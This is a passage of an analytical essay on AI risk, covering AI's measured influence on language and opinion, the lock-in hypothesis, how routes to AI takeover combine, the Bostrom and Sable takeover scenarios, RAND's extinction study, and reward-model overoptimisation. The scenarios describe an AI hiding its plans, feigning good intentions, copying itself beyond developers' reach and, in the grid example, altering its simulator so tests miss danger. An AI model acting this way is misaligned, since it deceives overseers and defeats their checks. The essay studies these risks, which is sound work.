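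Some researchers reject the comparison between cultural change and biological evolution. *An Evolutionary Framework for Culture* (2012) objects that the comparison treats people as passive imitators, when they rework ideas as they think about them. *Why Cognitive Science is Needed for a Viable Theoretical Framework* (2018) adds that cultural variation is not random, so the resulting culture may reflect whatever biased the supply of ideas. If so, AI systems that write people's first drafts could influence culture a good deal even if people chose freely among the drafts.

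### From chatbots to human speech

Changes in vocabulary are the easiest to measure. Early versions of ChatGPT greatly overused words such as "delve" and "meticulous", which soon became more common in scientific papers. But researchers might have pasted them in from ChatGPT. In *Empirical Evidence of Large Language Model's Influence on Human Spoken Communication* (2024), Yakura, Lopez-Lopez and colleagues therefore studied unscripted speech. Their data now cover 824,634 podcast episodes, up to April 2026. For each word, they estimated how its use would have changed without ChatGPT by combining data on other words whose use had followed the same trend before ChatGPT's release.

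In science and technology podcasts, "delve" rose to about 44% above this estimate 13 to 18 months after the release. The rise was about 30% in education and business podcasts, and sports podcasts showed no rise. Of the 36 words that ChatGPT favoured most, 28 became more common, 13 of them by clearly more than chance would explain.

Yakura and colleagues also ran an experiment in which 496 people played a picture-guessing game with a chatbot. The chatbot used one of two synonyms for each object, such as "mug" instead of "cup". After three minutes of unrelated puzzles, the players described new pictures aloud. They used the chatbot's word 58% of the time and the other synonym 23% of the time. Only 15 of them had noticed anything odd about the chatbot's vocabulary.

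The finding about podcasts has some independent support. *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites a separate analysis of 22 million words of podcast speech that found the same shift. But use of "delve" in science and technology podcasts later fell to 15% below the estimate. By then people had begun to recognise the word as a sign of AI writing, and OpenAI's newer models used it much less.

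These results do not show that speech has become less varied. *When the Feature Pool Goes Algorithmic* (2026) points out that this stronger claim needs evidence that the alternatives are disappearing. Yakura and colleagues found no matching decline in the words ChatGPT tends to avoid.

### Whether AI makes writing and opinions more alike

Controlled experiments give better evidence of narrowing. In a study by Doshi and Hauser, some short-story writers could see an idea from an AI system. Their stories were better but more similar to one another.

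In *AI Suggestions Homogenize Writing Toward Western Styles and Diminish Cultural Nuances*, Agarwal, Naaman and Vashistha (2024) asked 60 Indians and 58 Americans to write about subjects such as their favourite food and festival. GPT-4o gave some of them automatic suggestions, and often proposed pizza and Christmas. The AI wrote about 53% of the text in the assisted Indians' essays and 42% in the assisted Americans'. The suggestions made the Indians write more like Americans, and some described their own festivals as an outsider might. The participants were paid to write at least 50 words on each subject, so they may have accepted suggestions they would reject in a letter to a friend.

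It is much harder to tell whether whole communities are becoming more alike. Researchers usually have a language model turn each text into a list of numbers x, scaled to length 1, and then average the similarity of every pair among n texts:

H = (sum of xᵢ · xⱼ over all pairs i ≠ j) ÷ n(n − 1).

H is meant to rise when people say more similar things. Using this measure, Fengming Liu found that conservatives on two Reddit forums became more alike after ChatGPT's release, while liberals changed much less. Liu and Shu (2026) re-examined that result in *Embedding Cosine Measures Text Length Before It Measures Homogenization* and found that it was mostly due to comment length. Cutting the same comments to 150 words instead of ten raised H by eight times the change Liu had reported. When they replaced every comment with a random one of similar length, 81% of the difference between conservatives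 and liberals remained. Once they corrected for length, the difference disappeared.

Answers on two large technical Stack Exchange sites also seemed to become more alike after ChatGPT's release, but this was a measurement error caused by the answers becoming longer. Doshi and Hauser's result held up when checked for the same error, so AI assistance does make writing more alike in experiments.

Writing assistants can also affect opinions. In *Co-Writing with Opinionated Language Models Affects Users' Views*, Jakesch, Bhat and colleagues (2023) had 1,506 people write about whether social media is good for society. An assistant that favoured one side changed what people wrote and what they said they believed afterwards. In *Biased AI Writing Assistants Shift Users’ Attitudes on Societal Issues*, Sterling Williams-Ceci, Mor Naaman and colleagues report a similar effect on other issues in two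 experiments with 2,582 people. According to Digital Watch's *Biased AI suggestions shift societal attitudes*, warning people about the bias did not prevent the shift, and the suggestions had more effect than reading ready-made arguments.

*Reactive Writers* (2026) offers an explanation of how AI writing assistants may influence people's opinions. People who write with an assistant spend less time searching their own memories for ideas and more time judging and extending its suggestions. They may then come to regard the result as their own opinion.

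### The lock-in hypothesis

An AI system's influence could grow if the system learned from the people it had influenced. Qiu, He and colleagues argue in *The Lock-in Hypothesis* (2025) that this loop could leave a population permanently convinced of something false. Suppose a woman tells a chatbot what she believes, the developer trains the next version on conversations like hers, and that version repeats the belief to her. She takes this as independent confirmation, although the chatbot is partly repeating her own opinion. If everyone does the same, people become more confident without any new evidence.

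In their mathematical model, n people try to estimate some quantity from their own observations and from the AI's opinion, while the AI learns only from them. Let λ₁ be the weight the AI gives to each person's belief, and λ₂ the weight each person gives to the AI's. A weight of 0 means ignoring the other's belief, and 1 means treating it as being as reliable as one's own. The group reaches the truth if

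n λ₁ λ₂ ≤ 1

and fails to reach it if the product is larger. With 100 people, weights just above 0.1 are enough for failure.

This makes lock-in look almost inevitable for a chatbot with millions of users, but only if λ₁ stays the same as n grows. Qiu and colleagues note that trust in each individual usually falls as a group gets larger. If the AI divides a fixed total weight c equally among its users, then λ₁ = c/n, and the condition for failure becomes cλ₂ > 1, however many users there are. The model also assumes people never talk to one another and never realise they are hearing their own views again. Fact-checking, or an AI system with its own sources of evidence, would weaken the loop.

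The researchers then simulated 100 people with copies of a small language model, and had another copy act as an expert who secretly drew its views from the group. On all four topics tested, opinions converged near one extreme. This shows that the mechanism can work among language models instructed to trust an authority, but real people may be more stubborn.

Qiu and colleagues found mixed evidence in about 838,000 conversations that people had with ChatGPT models over a year. On moral, political and religious subjects, users' messages became less diverse with GPT-4 but more diverse with GPT-3.5. Diversity turned downwards when a new version replaced an old one, although in one of the three cases this depended on the measure. Among the heaviest users, all six measures pointed towards a loss of diversity after such changes, but only two of the results were statistically significant. Qiu and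 colleagues say they do not know why the drops occurred. People may use a new version for different tasks.

### From small effects to a civilisation's values

This kind of homogenisation is unintended. Nobody at OpenAI planned to make podcasters say "delve", for example. Because the process has no goal, nothing in particular keeps its effects harmless or drives them towards disaster.

People already try to steer culture toward values they have chosen. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require AI services offered to the public to uphold "core socialist values". A superintelligence that wanted people to accept its authority might do something similar without announcing it.

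Culture could also change mainly through AI systems dealing with one another. If they wrote most contracts, software and reports for other AI systems to read, they could develop conventions that people had never chosen and could not easily understand. Later systems would learn from that material, and people would have less and less say in what was kept. Brinkmann and colleagues discuss *model collapse*, in which repeated training on machine-made text narrows a model's output, and suggest that human contributions may prevent it. Yakura and colleagues worry that human language is no longer independent of AI. That is true in principle, but so far they have found the change in only a small number of words.

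The measured effects are much too limited to establish that a superintelligence could have civilisation-scale power. People can switch from saying "cup" to "mug" without consequence, but they may lose their family if they give up their religion. *When Stereotypes GTG* (2024) notes that deeply held attitudes, unlike weaker beliefs, are difficult to change in a lasting way. No experiment has tested whether AI can change a population's basic values over years, let alone move people towards a chosen set of values.

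But a superintelligence would have advantages that ChatGPT lacked. If most people used its assistants, it could see how they responded and adjust its approach. It could also avoid anything as recognisable as a favourite word. Yakura and colleagues simulated a social network in which one speaker never changed its vocabulary, and that speaker's word spread much further when the speaker was at the centre of the network. People would be safer if they used many competing assistants. Most cultural change is slow, which would also give them time to notice, but that would help less if the change affected what they would object to.

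### Printing, broadcasting and recommendation algorithms

Earlier media show that a technology can change the culture of a whole civilisation without giving its makers or owners power over that civilisation. Johannes Gutenberg printed indulgences for the Catholic Church, and about sixty years later the printing press spread Martin Luther's attack on them across Europe. Printing transformed religion, but no printer could decide what Europeans would believe.

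| Medium | What it changed | What limits one controller |
|---|---|---|
| Printing | Cheap, identical copies | Rival printers, and readers who can compare texts |
| Broadcasting | One voice reaches millions at once | Everybody hears the same message, so critics can answer it |
| Recommendation algorithms | Software selects what each person sees | The software mostly selects from what people have made |
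| Chatbots | Software writes something new for each person | Rival chatbots, and whatever else people read and hear |

Broadcasting is the closest precedent for central control of culture, and governments have often monopolised it. But even Nazi radio, as described earlier, increased hostility to Jews only where antisemitism was already strong. Chatbots are as centralised as early broadcasting, with a few companies serving hundreds of millions of people, but chatbot conversations are private. A critic can record a broadcast and reply to it, but cannot easily find out what a chatbot told a million people separately.

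Recommendation algorithms show why we should not assume that a system with a large reach has a large effect. Qiu and colleagues cite experiments for and against the common expectation that these algorithms would trap users in echo chambers, where they would see only views they already held. They also say that systematic reviews have not reached a definite conclusion.

### Harmful steering and ordinary change

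Influence on a culture is not harmful merely because it is deliberate or lacks consent. Every generation influences the next without its consent. The campaigners who turned public opinion against slavery meant to change their society's values, and most people are glad they succeeded. However, they argued in public, and their opponents could reply.

Three questions help separate such a campaign from harmful steering. Could people find out who was trying to change their views, and why? Could they still hear and spread the alternatives? Could they change their minds later if the new view turned out badly? A secret effort to make people accept an AI system's authority would fail the first test, and lock-in would fail the other two. Asking people afterwards whether they approve is less useful, because the steering may have changed what they approve of.

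A loss of diversity is not always harmful. If everybody stopped believing a false conspiracy theory, opinion would become less diverse and more accurate. *Human–LLM Collaboration Is Transforming Complexity Metrics in Scientific Texts* (2026) cites research in which conversations with chatbots reduced belief in conspiracy theories and helped groups with different views agree. This suggests that AI could improve public reasoning. But a chatbot that can talk people out of a false belief might also talk them out of a true one, so the benefit depends on who chooses its aims and whether people can check its claims.

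AI could also increase cultural diversity. After AlphaGo, Go players invented moves that neither earlier players nor the machine had used. Brinkmann and colleagues think AI systems could help revive dying languages and combine ideas from fields whose experts seldom meet, although poor training data could cause the same systems to erode the languages of small communities. *Human Thinking under Plural LLM Assistance* (2026) suggests that several specialised assistants might give writers a wider range of ideas than a single general one, but might also distract them. If all of those assistants came from one system with its own aims, however, the variety could be superficial, and people might have more ideas but no independent source of them.

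## Whether the argument needs any particular route

None of the routes described so far is sure to give an AI system power over civilisation. Molecular machines may never work as their advocates imagine, and the measured effects of persuasion and cultural influence are modest. The usual reply to these doubts is premise 3, that one successful route is enough.

### How the chances combine

Suppose a system has three routes to power, each with a 20% chance of success, and that they succeed or fail independently. The chance that all three fail is 0.8³, or 51%, so the chance that at least one works is 49%. With ten such routes, it would be 89%.

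The result is very different if the routes depend on the same condition. Suppose every route works if and only if the system can get a copy of itself beyond its developers' reach, and it has a 20% chance of doing so. Its chance of success is then 20%, whether it has three routes or thirty.

Most cases probably lie in between. If the shared condition holds with probability c, and each of n routes then works with probability w, the chance that at least one works is

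c × [1 − (1 − w)ⁿ].

This can never be larger than c. In every row of the table, a single route has the same 20% chance of success.

| Chance that the shared condition holds | Chance that each route then works | At least one of 3 works | At least one of 30 works |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 20% | 49% | 99.9% |
| 40% | 50% | 35% | 40% |
| 25% | 80% | 25% | 25% |
| 20% | 100% | 20% | 20% |

Routes that look separate can also be steps in one plan, so counting them proves little without knowing how they are connected. If a system needed manipulation to get a laboratory, the laboratory to make a weapon, and the weapon to defeat a government, all three steps would have to work. If each step had a 20% chance of working, the plan's chance of success would be under 1%.

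### What the routes have in common

To take over by almost any route, a superintelligence needs computers to run on, money, and some connection to the outside world. A system confined to one isolated machine cannot order equipment or hire anyone, although it might still manipulate the people who read its answers.

A plot also needs time to work undetected. If people have a 5% chance of discovering it each month, it has a 54% chance of staying hidden for a year but only a 5% chance of staying hidden for five years. Good monitoring therefore hinders slow routes more than fast ones. People may also be able to stop a plot they didn't foresee, once they notice it. In the discussion under *Superintelligence 8*, one participant worried that a system might trade its way to a large share of the world's wealth. Another replied that governments would close the stock markets, or make people buy shares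 in person, rather than let that happen.

The third condition is the *absence of comparable rivals*. Bostrom asked how capable an agent would have to be to take over much of the accessible universe if it were patient, careful about existential risks, internally coordinated and free of opponents. *Superintelligence 8* reports that the threshold seems low, and that human intelligence would be enough. Humanity has the intelligence but is neither united nor free of opponents. A system with rivals of similar ability would have the same problem.

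Rendall and colleagues give two reasons why a lead in AI might not last. The political scientist James Fearon argues that countermeasures could protect a country's nuclear deterrent even from a superintelligence, and other analysts expect espionage to wipe out any advantage quickly. Both points are about rival states, and they are less reassuring about rival systems because a stolen copy of a system might have the same goals as the original.

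Gradual disempowerment, described under "Control of institutions", does not fit this pattern. It needs no secrecy, and competition between systems drives it instead of preventing it, so it is the best candidate for an independent route. Close monitoring and a balance between rival systems might prevent every kind of takeover, but people could still hand over one decision after another to AI systems.

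### When an example fails

In 2023, readers of titotal's account of the attempt to build with diamond argued about what it meant for AI risk in general. One said nobody needs diamond-like machines to kill everyone, because highly engineered bacteria could do it. Another objected to the change of mechanism and told a story about a ship.

Alice has said ten times that the ship will sink because its boilers will explode. Bob, an expert on boilers, explains why they are fine. Alice answers that the ship will sink anyway, because it will hit a sandbar. She could still be right, but her listeners should now be somewhat less confident in her prediction, particularly if she leads a group that exists to warn people about the ship.

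A third reader replied that this misstated the original prediction, which had always been sabotage. The boilers were only one answer to people who kept asking how anyone could sabotage a ship. The reader imagined the saboteur as MacGyver, a television hero who escapes trouble with improvised gadgets, and said that learning that one trick would not work did not measurably change their estimate that he would sink the ship. The critic answered that if people's ten clearest examples had all failed, that would surely matter, so the failure of one must matter a little.

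The critic is right that confidence should fall. How far it should fall depends on whether the failure of one route is a reason to doubt the others. The table shows two ways of thinking about ten possible routes. In the middle column, each route has an independent 20% chance of working. In the right-hand column, takeover may be easy, in which case each route has a 60% chance, or hard, in which case each has a 5% chance. These two possibilities start out equally likely.

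| Routes shown to fail | Chance that another works, if routes are independent | Chance that another works, if takeover may be easy or hard |
|---|---|---|
| None | 89% | 70% |
| 1 | 87% | 56% |
| 3 | 79% | 35% |

In the right-hand column, each failure is also evidence that takeover is hard in general. This seems closer to the truth, because the obstacles to molecular manufacturing, such as slow experiments and unexpected faults, would also affect other new technologies.

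Titotal found that human researchers had made little progress on molecular machinery, which is much weaker than showing that it cannot work. But Yudkowsky had offered this machinery as a lower bound, so if it turns out to be doubtful, his claim may still be true, though it would need other support.

### Predicting the winner but not the moves

Advocates often say they should not have to name the route. Someone playing a much stronger chess player can be confident of losing without knowing which moves will beat them. Anyone who could predict those moves would be just as strong a player.

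Chess ratings make this kind of prediction exact. If one player is rated d points above another, the stronger player's expected score per game is

1 ÷ (1 + 10^(−d/400)),

which comes to 91% for a lead of 400 points. The formula contains no information about moves. It works because ratings summarise the results of many earlier games, played from the same starting position under the same rules. Nobody has a record of contests between superintelligences and civilisations. The starting position would not be equal either, and in chess a large enough handicap can cancel out a great difference in skill.

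The analogy also assumes that the stronger side has a winning move to find. There is none in noughts and crosses, where a sensible ten-year-old can draw every game against a perfect player. Examples such as molecular machines and engineered diseases are meant to show that taking over the world is more like chess than noughts and crosses, so they are part of the evidence and critics are entitled to test them.

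Being unable to say how a superintelligence would win is only weak evidence that it couldn't. According to *Nanotechnology and Protein Synthesis*, a scientist in 1850 would have struggled to guess many of the inventions of the next hundred years. Someone in 1850 could still have correctly predicted that an army from 1950 would beat any army of their own day, without being able to describe a bomber. But the 1950 army relied on factories built over the intervening century, while a superintelligence would have to start with the factories of its own time.

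### Two takeover scenarios

Bostrom's scenario has four stages. Researchers build a system that becomes increasingly useful for improving itself. It then takes over most of that work, and its abilities grow very quickly. Next it prepares in secret, pretending to be well-meaning and escaping human control if it has to. Finally it acts openly, perhaps starting by killing people to remove opposition. In Bostrom's illustration of this last stage, molecular machines that have spread unnoticed around the world produce weapons everywhere at once.

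The AI in the scenario from *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* does not need nanotechnology to take control. According to SuperSummary's study guide to the book, a company called Galvanic trains an advanced reasoning model named Sable. Sable gets copies of itself running outside the company's control, acquires money and human helpers, and eventually causes a pandemic. The survivors then depend on AI for medical help and for the work that the dead used to do.

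AI in Context's *Differences between the Sable scenario in If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* explains how a video version departs from the book, where the pandemic comes in several waves and Sable reasons in raw numbers instead of words. AI in Context describes such reasoning as one of several abilities that the most powerful current models lack but could plausibly have within a few years. It would help Sable stay undetected, because its developers could not simply read its plans.

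| | Bostrom's scenario | The Sable scenario |
|---|---|---|
| Physical means | Molecular machines | Engineered disease |
| Manipulation | Developers must trust the system, and somebody must carry out its first laboratory work | Helpers must keep working for it over a long period |
| Institutions | They must fail to notice the preparations | They must also come to rely on AI after the disaster |
| Need for human labour | Little, once the machines exist | Continues until robots can replace people |

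The comparison suggests that removing nanotechnology makes the Sable scenario more physically plausible, but the system then needs more people to cooperate with it for longer, and any of them could lead to its discovery. Much of the difficulty therefore moves from the laboratory to human behaviour. Both scenarios also depend on manipulation, so physical technology and manipulation are not independent routes in either.

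### RAND's search for an extinction scenario

*On the Extinction Risk from Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a study by the American research organisation RAND, examines physical threats other than nanotechnology. Michael Vermeer, who proposed the study, describes it in Scientific American's *Could AI Really Kill Off Humans?*. He worked with an engineer and a mathematician, and they began with the hypothesis that nobody can describe a scenario in which AI is conclusively an extinction threat, because people are too adaptable, numerous and widely scattered. They then tried to disprove it. They asked only whether an AI system could cause extinction, not whether it would try, and they counted only the death of every human being as extinction.

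The team considered three ways AI could lead to nuclear war. Governments could give it a part in launch decisions, it could deceive leaders with propaganda or false sensor data, or it could take control of weapons without permission. The team found no plausible way for any of these to cause extinction. Even if all of the world's 12,000 or so warheads exploded, they would produce less ash than the meteor that wiped out the dinosaurs and could not irradiate all the usable farmland, so some people would probably survive.

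A pathogen that killed 99.99% of people would still leave more than 800,000 alive, and Vermeer writes that a few thousand could eventually revive the species. The RAND team still considered an engineered pandemic a plausible extinction threat, though it could not determine how likely extinction was. The main obstacle is that some communities would isolate themselves, so the AI would have to find and kill them separately. By then, the infrastructure it ran on would almost certainly have shut down, according to the report as quoted in The Sociable's *RAND wargames to see if AI could wipe out humanity* (2025).

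Deliberate heating could do more damage than ordinary climate change, which would leave some places habitable, such as the poles. Some industrial gases trap far more heat than carbon dioxide and last for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them, less than the mass of plastic made each year, would be enough to make the whole planet uninhabitable. The report calls this a true extinction threat and a possible refutation of the team's hypothesis, though it adds that AI's part in it is unclear. An industry of nearly that size would be extremely difficult to hide.

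The RAND team concluded that an AI system would need four things to cause extinction: the objective of doing so, control over key physical systems, the ability to hide what it was doing and persuade people to help, and the ability to keep running without people to maintain it. Persuasion is again a shared requirement, this time for three quite different physical threats. Vermeer also thinks someone could plausibly build a system that meets all four requirements, perhaps unintentionally.

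The methods might be more dangerous in combination, because one could finish what another had begun. The Sociable also quotes the report's warning that a much smaller population would be more vulnerable to the next natural disaster. But the report covers only dangers that people already understand, so although it is good evidence that extinction is harder to cause than films suggest, it is much weaker evidence about what a superintelligence might invent.

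Existential Risk Observatory's *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction* makes a different criticism, arguing that a system that had already taken control could spend as long as it liked on whatever plan it had. It adds that history's genocides show that whoever controls a population can kill it with simple technology. This weakens RAND's conclusions about isolated survivors and failing power stations, which assume that the killing comes before the takeover. But the argument starts after humans have lost control, so it doesn't explain how they would lose it.

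### Extinction, collapse and disempowerment

The order matters because a failure can be permanent without causing extinction. Sienicki and Sienicki distinguish extinction from permanent disempowerment and from irreversible collapse, in which people survive but can never restore a viable civilisation, even one unlike the present one. They insist that evidence for a severe disaster is not yet evidence for any of these outcomes, because one must also explain why intervention, adaptation and recovery would all fail.

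RAND's four requirements apply with different force to extinction, collapse and disempowerment. To cause extinction, a system must kill people in even the most remote villages, after most of the people who ran its power stations have died. Collapse might not require hunting down the survivors, but they could have thousands of years to rebuild with libraries and scrap metal. Disempowerment requires no deaths, and people could keep maintaining the machines that ruled them. A system could therefore have civilisation-scale power without being able to kill everyone. Premise 5 requires only that people could not reverse the outcome, so RAND's doubts about extinction do not refute it.

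### Four ways to survive

*AI Survival Stories* (Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne, 2025) examines how humanity might survive AI, whereas most writers on these dangers describe how it might be destroyed. The paper starts from an argument with two premises, that AI systems will become extremely powerful and that extremely powerful systems will destroy humanity. Humanity survives if either premise is false, and the paper describes two ways each could be false. It deliberately leaves open whether the destruction would come from weapons, a virus or gradual economic disempowerment.

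| Survival story | Why humanity survives | Main difficulty | What people should do if they rely on it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical plateau | Science never produces extremely powerful AI | Recent progress, and the money and talent behind it | Very little |
| Cultural plateau | Humanity bans the research | Each developer gains by continuing | Use accidents to win support for a ban |
| Alignment | Powerful systems have goals that keep them from destroying humanity | Conflict over resources, and over people's plans to control AI | Create conditions in which AI is content to coexist |
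| Oversight | People reliably detect and disable dangerous systems | More powerful systems need ever more reliable safeguards | Prevent accidents and monitor systems closely |

Cappelen and colleagues call a system extremely powerful if it has the abilities needed to threaten humanity's survival. RAND's findings are mainly relevant to the technical plateau, because the harder it is to destroy humanity, the further AI must advance before it counts as extremely powerful. But Cappelen and colleagues, like Karnofsky, think human-level systems could be enough if there were millions of them. They also define destruction broadly, to include near-extinction and a loss of people's ability to make meaningful choices about their lives, but not a world in which AI merely holds political power.

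A ban would have to last for thousands of years, the period under consideration. One version would allow existing systems but forbid more powerful ones, and the line between them would be hard to draw. Stricter versions would outlaw machine learning, or even programming languages. States might enforce a ban by treaty, as they do with chemical weapons, or a taboo might develop like the one against cloning people.

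Here the arithmetic of many routes works in humanity's favour, because only one of the four stories has to come true. Let p₁ to p₄ be the chances that each story succeeds, given that the ones before it have failed. The chance of destruction is then

(1 − p₁)(1 − p₂)(1 − p₃)(1 − p₄).

Cappelen and colleagues argue that anyone who denies that the risk is significant must be unreasonably confident in the survival stories. If each story has a 50% chance of holding, the risk is about 6%. If each has a 20% chance, the risk is 41%. To get the risk below 1% with equal chances, each would need at least a 68% chance. That is a demanding requirement, because it includes being at least 68% sure that oversight would work on systems that were already extremely powerful and had dangerous goals.

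Oversight is especially demanding over such a long period. If the chance of a fatal failure were one in a thousand each year, humanity would have a 14% chance of surviving 2,000 years. In a reply to critics, Cappelen and colleagues also doubt that people could deter AI systems vastly more powerful than themselves. They add that over thousands of years, even nation-states pose a serious risk of a catastrophe on the scale of extinction.

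They maintain that the four stories face structurally independent difficulties, but this is doubtful for at least three of the stories. A race between developers makes a ban harder to agree, leaves less time for work on alignment, and rewards companies that cut back on oversight. Slowing such a race could therefore make survival more likely by all three routes.

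## Why power makes small errors in goals dangerous

Survival through alignment requires powerful systems to have goals that people can live with. But developers can only give a machine a *proxy goal*, a measurable stand-in for what people want that leaves something out. The omission is often harmless in a weak system. If a delivery firm sets its route-planning software to minimise driving time and forgets about noise, the worst result is some annoyed residents on a few streets. The omission would matter far more if the software could also knock down houses to widen the roads.

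### The omnipotence test

Yudkowsky (2016) proposed a thought experiment for AI designers in *Omnipotence test for AI safety*, an entry on Arbital, a website about AI alignment and mathematics. Designers imagine that their system suddenly knows every fact and can bring about any outcome by choosing it. The system passes the test if it would still do what they intended, or would at least fail safely, for example by pausing to ask them. If it would do serious harm, they should treat that as a bug, in line with his 2006 advice to design for absolute power.

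The test is meant to expose designs that are safe only if somebody has guessed correctly what the system cannot learn or do. It does not assume that omnipotence is possible. Yudkowsky imagines NASA discovering that its software would crash, and a rocket's engines explode, if four planets lined up. The engineers would fix the program even if the planets were not due to line up for a century, because the crash would show that they had handled some general case wrongly. Similarly, developers who plan to watch for sudden gains in ability and press a pause button are assuming that they can react in time. Yudkowsky would prefer a system that notices its own new abilities and stops until somebody approves their use. He accepts physical barriers, but only as a second line of defence.

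A commenter replied that this test demands a lot when many AI systems work together, since each would have to remain safe even if it alone became omniscient. He did not expect a huge gap in power to open without the other systems noticing, and he thought designers could say fairly precisely how large a gap was safe. Engineers similarly design bridges to carry a stated load, but they can measure that load, whereas there is no agreed scale for the power of an AI system. Until there is one, the test is useful for finding hidden assumptions, even if no real system could pass it completely.

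### A goal that leaves something out

In *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021) worked out when omitting something from a machine's goal becomes harmful. In their model, people care about L features of the world, and more of any feature is better. Physical limits prevent all of them from increasing indefinitely. The machine's goal includes only J of these features, where J is less than L, and the machine keeps changing the world until it has done as well on those J as it can.

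Their main theorem has two conditions. First, for any level of value u, the possible states of the world worth at least u to people form a closed and bounded set. Loosely, if the world is pushed far enough in any direction, the result is either impossible or undesirable. Second, some feature that the goal omits can fall low enough. If both conditions hold, pursuing any fixed, incomplete goal eventually leaves people with less than u, however low u is. The first condition is likely to hold when returns diminish, so that the more people have of something, the less they gain from another unit relative to its cost.

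A small example shows the mechanism. Suppose people have 30 units of resources to divide among three things, a, b and c, and value the result at

ln a + ln b + ln c.

Three quantities, a, b and c, start at 10 units each. The system's goal is to maximise ln a + ln b, because its designers forgot c. It therefore takes as much as it can from c and divides the proceeds equally between a and b.

| Units the system can take from c | Left in c | System's score | Value to people |
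|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 4.61 | 6.91 |
| 2 | 8 | 4.80 | 6.88 |
| 4 | 6 | 4.97 | 6.76 |
| 6 | 4 | 5.13 | 6.52 |
| 8 | 2 | 5.28 | 5.97 |
| 9 | 1 | 5.35 | 5.35 |
| 9.99 | 0.01 | 5.42 | 0.81 |

The goal is the same in every row, and only the system's power changes. A system that can move 2 units does so little harm that people might never notice. One that can take nearly everything destroys most of the value, and it does so for almost nothing, since taking c from 1 unit down to 0.01 raises its score by only 0.07. If something prevented c from falling below 5 units, people would never have less than 6.66, which is why the theorem needs its second condition. (Logarithms exist only for positive amounts, while the theorem allows any amount, so the example illustrates the result without being a strict case of it.)

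Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give a more familiar example, a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community, but put only the first two in the goal because the others are harder to measure. In their model, total value rises at first and then falls below where it started, whichever two features the designers choose. They did not take these results from measurements of a real site.

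Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also found ways to avoid the loss. The machine could leave every omitted feature as it was, although it is hard to protect things that nobody has listed. Or people could keep revising the goal so that it contains whatever matters most at the time. In the example, once c has fallen to 8 units, another unit of c is worth more than another unit of a or b, so people would put c back into the goal. Revising the goal works only if the machine wastes nothing, changes the world slowly enough for people to react, and does not interfere with the revisions. A system with power over a whole civilisation could easily violate the last two conditions.

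### Over-optimised language models

Developers of language models have met a mild form of this problem. They often train a *reward model* to predict which of two answers people would prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Gao, Schulman and Hilton (2022) measured the effects of too much of this training in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. Collecting enough human judgements would have been expensive, so they used a large reward model in place of people and trained smaller ones to imitate it. As they optimised a language model against one of the smaller models, its score from the large model rose and later fell, while its score from the smaller model kept rising.

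When they simply generated n answers and kept the one the imitation liked best, the gain in true score closely followed

R = d(α − βd),

where d measures how far the chosen answers have moved from what the model would originally have written, and α and β depend on the reward model. The gain is largest at d = α/2β. At twice that distance it has disappeared, and beyond that the answers are worse than with no optimisation at all. Gao and colleagues chose this formula using values of n up to 1,000, and it went on to predict the results up to 60,000.

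One of the study's findings counts against a simple link between ability and harm. A language model with 6 billion parameters reached its best true score at almost the same distance as one with 1.2 billion, and did not exploit the imitation more. But the study compared only two sizes, and both models could only write text.

Tests on newer models show the same problem. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) trained Anthropic's Claude Haiku 4.5 to plan experiments for alignment research. An untrained copy of Haiku graded the plans, and the stronger Claude Opus 4.5 stood in for a human expert. The expert's scores rose at first, but over-optimisation set in within a few hundred training steps. Even at the best stopping point, Haiku had improved only 39% as much as it did when the expert graded everything. *Better Call Reward* (2026)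 rewarded a legal model for features such as citations and legal jargon. The proxy score rose from −0.5 to 1.7 while the true score stayed near zero.

More data helps, but slowly. Aouad, El Gadarri and Farias (2026), in *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization*, repeated the approach of Gao and colleagues with a 70-billion-parameter model in place of the people. They found that the best achievable gain grows roughly as

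√(min{ln M, K}),

where M is the number of comparisons used to train the reward model and K, which is d², is how far developers let the language model move. Optimisation is therefore useful only until K reaches about ln M. Collecting ten times as many comparisons raises that limit by just 2.3.

An error in a proxy matters when it favours some behaviour that the system can produce more of. By contrast, *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the simple case of a reward model that scores every answer too high by the same amount. It still ranks the answers correctly, so optimising against it does no harm.

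Revising the goal also works to some extent, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's theory suggests. When Ye and Benton repeatedly retrained the grader on the expert's comments, Haiku made the full improvement with a tenth of the expert judgements needed to grade everything. But they found over-optimisation difficult to undo, and the survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports that each further round of retraining brings less benefit. The expert was also much more capable than the system it was correcting, whereas people supervising a superintelligence would be much less capable than it.

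### Forbidding one strategy at a time

If designers forbid a harmful strategy but leave the system's goal unchanged, the system will choose whichever permitted strategy scores highest, which may be very similar to the forbidden one. Yudkowsky called this the problem of the "nearest unblocked strategy". Tax authorities face the same difficulty when they close one loophole and accountants look for the next.

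*Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2026) describes an AI system that maintains the software for an electricity grid. Its goal is to have few outages and pass regular simulation tests. Most outages happen because safety equipment shuts down part of the grid when a sensor reading exceeds a limit, so the system raises the limits. It then alters the simulator so that the tests don't reveal the danger. If the operators forbade both changes, the system might adjust the sensors instead.

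Harmful plans become harder to rule out as a system grows more powerful, because it has more strategies to choose from. If a thousand harmful plans score better than the best harmless one, forbidding 999 of them still leaves one. Tax law also leaves loopholes, but it still raises a great deal of money because most loopholes cost the state only part of its revenue and the state can close them afterwards. Fixing loopholes after they are found fails when a single unblocked plan could do permanent damage.

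In the entry on the omnipotence test, Yudkowsky proposes listing what a system may do instead of what it may not, so that new abilities would remain unused until people had approved them. *Deep Deceptiveness*, an essay cited in *An artificially structured argument for expecting AGI ruin*, considers training a system to stop thinking whenever it approaches a dangerous topic. The system might still reach the conclusion it was trained to avoid through a topic that nobody had marked as dangerous, or it might become useless because dangerous and harmless topics overlap so much.

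Marklund and colleagues tried to prove that patching cannot succeed in general. They consider a system with a fixed goal that depends only on outcomes, and ask how much information about people's wishes the goal must contain to be safe once the system is capable enough. Their lower bound, in bits, is

(1/p) × [V log₂(V/W) + (1 − V) log₂((1 − V)/(1 − W))].

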